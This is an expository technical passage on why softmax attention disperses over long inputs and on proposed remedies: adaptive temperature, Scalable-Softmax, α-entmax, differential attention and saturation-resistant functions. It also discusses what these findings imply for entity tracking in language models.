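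Sharpening can't correct a wrong ranking, because lowering the temperature increases the weight ratio between any higher-scoring item and a lower-scoring one, even when the higher score is wrong. Suppose the right item has a priority of 0.9995 and no offset, while a rival has a priority of 0.9990 and an offset of 0.002. The rival's score is higher by 0.0015. At a temperature of 0.01, it gets 1.16 times the right item's weight, and at 0.0001 it gets more than three million times as much.

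Setting the temperature to zero still doubled this network's accuracy, from 17.6% to 36.3%, so dispersion was a problem as well as too little resolution. Veličković and colleagues had expected a temperature of zero to lower the accuracy of trained networks, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. In Mohsenvand's replication, the gain from removing dispersion was evidently larger than that loss.

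The evidence for the offsets is strong within these experiments. Mohsenvand predicted each network's accuracy at 4,096 items from its offsets alone and came within 0.5 percentage points on average. But the replication did up to 18.5 points worse than the original at some sizes, and Mohsenvand didn't examine the original networks. According to the preprint, AI systems wrote the code and the proofs under Mohsenvand's direction, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

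### Errors that build up in loops

The third kind of failure doesn't depend on how many items compete at one step. Mohsenvand trained a looped network to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can before backing up. For each point the search reached, the network had to name the point from which the search had reached it. At depths the network had seen in training, the right answer led by about 15 logits. At greater depths, the lead fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network named the wrong point when the lead was negative.

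A version that rebuilt its internal state in every loop, from the input and a set of yes-or-no results, answered everything correctly on graphs of 64 points in all three training runs. The version that carried its state from one loop to the next scored between 76% and 97%. The two versions also differed in other ways, such as how they represented positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of carrying the state. A language model that follows a long series of moves or swaps also has to pass intermediate results along, and might lose accuracy in a similar way.

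### Temperatures that adapt

The simplest remedy for dispersion is to lower the temperature when attention is too spread out. Veličković and colleagues calculate it from the entropy H of the head's weights:

θ ≈ 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴).

They found the formula by fitting a curve to the best temperatures for many example sets, and they cap the temperature at 1. For entropies between 2 and 5, the formula gives a temperature of about 0.42 to 0.48, which slightly more than doubles the scores. This explains why the gains in the first table are small. They stress that the method only delays dispersion, since the theorem still applies at any fixed temperature above zero.

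A method called Scalable-Softmax raises the scores with the length of the input instead, and Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, compare it with their own. If the scores are multiplied by β log n, where β is a constant, the earlier formula for a leader with margin d becomes

w = n^(βd) / (n^(βd) + n − 1).

When βd is 1, the top-scoring item gets about half the weight, whatever the size of the set. When βd is 1.5, its weight rises from 0.81 among 16 items to 0.98 among 4,096, but when βd is 0.5, it falls from 0.21 to 0.015. The theorem no longer applies because the multiplied scores have no upper limit, but the method works only if the margin is already large enough.

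In maximum retrieval, where the head must pick the item with the highest priority, the gap between the top two scores shrinks as the set grows. If scores rise in proportion to priority, the softmax temperature would have to fall roughly as 1/n to keep the top item's share of the weight constant. This is much faster than 1/log n, which would be enough if the gap stayed fixed.

A single rule may not suit every head either. Vasylenko and colleagues trained a language model with 120 million parameters and let each head learn how to scale its scores with position. The heads learned clearly different patterns, and a multiple of log n fitted many of them poorly, so the researchers use a more flexible factor, a + β(log n)^γ. In their full method, each head computes β and γ from the current token, and a negative γ spreads attention more evenly as the text gets longer.

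### Weights of exactly zero

Vasylenko and colleagues apply this factor to α-entmax, the family of functions that Correia and colleagues had used to let heads ignore tokens completely. The weight of a token with score z is

w = max((α − 1)z − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where τ is a threshold chosen so that the weights add up to 1. A higher α makes the weights sparser, and as α approaches 1 the function becomes the softmax.

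With α = 2, the weight is the amount by which a score exceeds τ. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and a thousand others have scores of 1.2. Then τ is 1.4, so the first two get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the rest get zero. Adding another thousand tokens with scores of 1.2 would not change these weights. With only the original thousand, softmax would give the first token a weight of just 0.002.

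The function can avoid dispersion but isn't guaranteed to. New tokens that score above the threshold still receive some of the weight, and two nearly identical scores still get nearly identical weights. The function also doesn't correct a wrong ranking. A head may also give exactly zero weight to a token it needs. With ALiBi, for instance, this happens to any token distant enough for the distance penalty to push its score below the threshold.

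After training on sequences of 64 tokens, the combined method, ASEntmax, was 95.3% accurate at associative recall on sequences of about 65,000. This task, in which a model has to remember which values belong to which keys, is closer to entity tracking than maximum retrieval is, because the keys work somewhat like names. The result also depends on how the model encodes positions. All the methods Vasylenko and colleagues compared did better with a mixture of ALiBi heads and heads without any position code.

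### Subtracting one pattern from another

Differential attention computes two softmax patterns and subtracts one from the other, so that weight on irrelevant tokens cancels. If aᵢ and bᵢ are a token's weights in the two patterns, its new weight is aᵢ − bᵢ. Tran and colleagues argue that this disperses as well. With bounded scores, both weights lie between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so the difference between them satisfies

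|aᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ (e^δ − e^(−δ)) / n,

which also shrinks towards zero as n grows. Veličković and colleagues make a similar point more cautiously, saying that the subtraction may come too late if both patterns have already dispersed.

Subtracting one attention pattern from another can make the right token stand out even when its weight is small. Suppose one pattern gives the right token 0.02 and divides the rest evenly among 999 others, while the other pattern gives each of the 1,000 tokens 0.001. After the subtraction, the right token has a weight of 0.019 and each of the others has about −0.00002. The head's output is weak, but its direction depends on how the right token differs from the average of the others. A later layer could amplify that signal unless rounding error has already erased it.

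Tran and colleagues extended the theorem to any attention that applies a positive, continuous function to bounded scores and divides by the sum, so replacing the exponential with another such function doesn't avoid the problem. Restricting attention to a fixed window of tokens does avoid it, because the number of competing tokens no longer grows, but the head then can't retrieve anything outside its window.

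### When one token gets too much weight

All these remedies except the window try to protect the best candidate's weight. For some tasks that is the wrong goal. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to detect whether every number in a list is positive. The models did well on numbers similar to those in training, even in longer lists. But when a list contained one very large number, such as 70, the head put almost all its weight on that number, and the model classified the list as all positive even when it wasn't. The same models could correctly classify the individual numbers in such lists.

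This is called softmax saturation. Naim and colleagues suggest that a lead of about 4 is enough to bring the highest score's weight close to 1. By the earlier margin formula, that is true only when there are few tokens. With 40 tokens, a lead of 4 guarantees a weight of only 0.58. A number far outside the training range can produce a much larger lead.

Saturation is consistent with the dispersion theorem. The models in this study turn each number into a vector whose length grows with the number, so no fixed vocabulary bounds the scores. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, but a head can still concentrate on one of them if the spread of its scores is large enough for the length of the text.

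None of the existing alternatives that Naim and colleagues tried, including higher temperatures and entmax, consistently solved the problem. They propose to replace the exponential of a score x with

g(x) = (1 + b|x|)^(k · sgn(x)),

where b and k are learned and sgn(x) is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones. The weights are still each value of g divided by the sum. For scores of 10 and 2, the softmax makes the first weight about 3,000 times the second. With b = 1 and k = 2, the new function makes it only 13 times as large, so other tokens keep some influence.

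The change reduced errors on long lists and on lists with extreme numbers. It also lowered perplexity on web text from 21.9 to 19.7 in a language model with 114 million parameters, though the researchers lacked the resources to test larger models. The function is positive and continuous, so the extended theorem applies, and its weights must also disperse when scores are bounded. They probably disperse sooner than the softmax's because the function favors the highest-scoring token less strongly.

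In entity tracking, a head that looks up Bob's drink has to attend to one token, while a head that helps count repeated requests or collects the members of a group has to attend to several. Sharpening attention in every head could therefore improve lookup but make counting less accurate.

### From sets to names in a text

Synthetic sets make some problems look worse than they would be for named entities. Every item in maximum retrieval lies on a single scale, so adding items must bring some of them closer together. Names can differ in many directions, and a text can mention another person without making "Ann" and "Bob" more alike. The answers for different entities are also usually different words, so small weights on many wrong entities don't add up the way they do when thousands of items share ten classes. A text of a million tokens may contain only a few plausible candidates, while the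 rest score low.

Position in a list is closer to the synthetic case. The order of entities works like a scale, and models' codes for neighboring positions in a long list overlap. If the query for the tenth group matches the ninth slightly better than the tenth, lowering the temperature will put even more weight on the wrong group. Names with similar meanings or spellings might cause the same problem.

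Names also tend to span several tokens, which complicates the remedies. Veličković and colleagues had this problem with numbers when they moved from sets to CLRS-Text, a collection of thirty algorithmic tasks in written form. Their temperature formula pushes attention toward a single token, but the numbers often span several, so adding the formula to the trained model did not work well. It improved results on nearly all thirty tasks only when they also used it while fine-tuning Gemma 2B, so that the model could adjust its queries and keys.

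A similar intervention could show which problem occurs in text. When a model names the wrong entity, researchers could multiply all the scores in the relevant heads by the same factor. If the model then named the right entity, the scores had ranked it correctly but too much weight had gone to other tokens. If the wrong entity became more probable, the scores favored it. Researchers wouldn't have to build the correct answer into this test, as they would if they raised the correct entity's score by hand.

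Mohsenvand tested something closer to ordinary entity tracking, giving Qwen2.5-7B statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and then asking whether one person was another's ancestor. With 64 or more statements, the model answered at chance, although it could identify the direction of the relationship in almost every sentence when shown that sentence alone. A separate block with cold attention, trained on at most 16 statements, answered every test question correctly with up to 1,000. The block had a lot of help from a program that matched the names and pooled the model's readings of sentences with the same wording. The result shows that Qwen's main difficulty was combining the facts, but it doesn't show that its attention had dispersed.

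The advantage of cold attention was much smaller on stories people had written about families. Qwen found a relation in 31% of the pairs for which the story stated none. When the block treated each of Qwen's readings as either true or false, it answered 34.6% of questions correctly, barely more than the 33.3% Qwen achieved by reasoning step by step. When the block kept the probability of each reading and picked a single answer only at the end, by choosing the most probable chain, accuracy rose to 56.5%.
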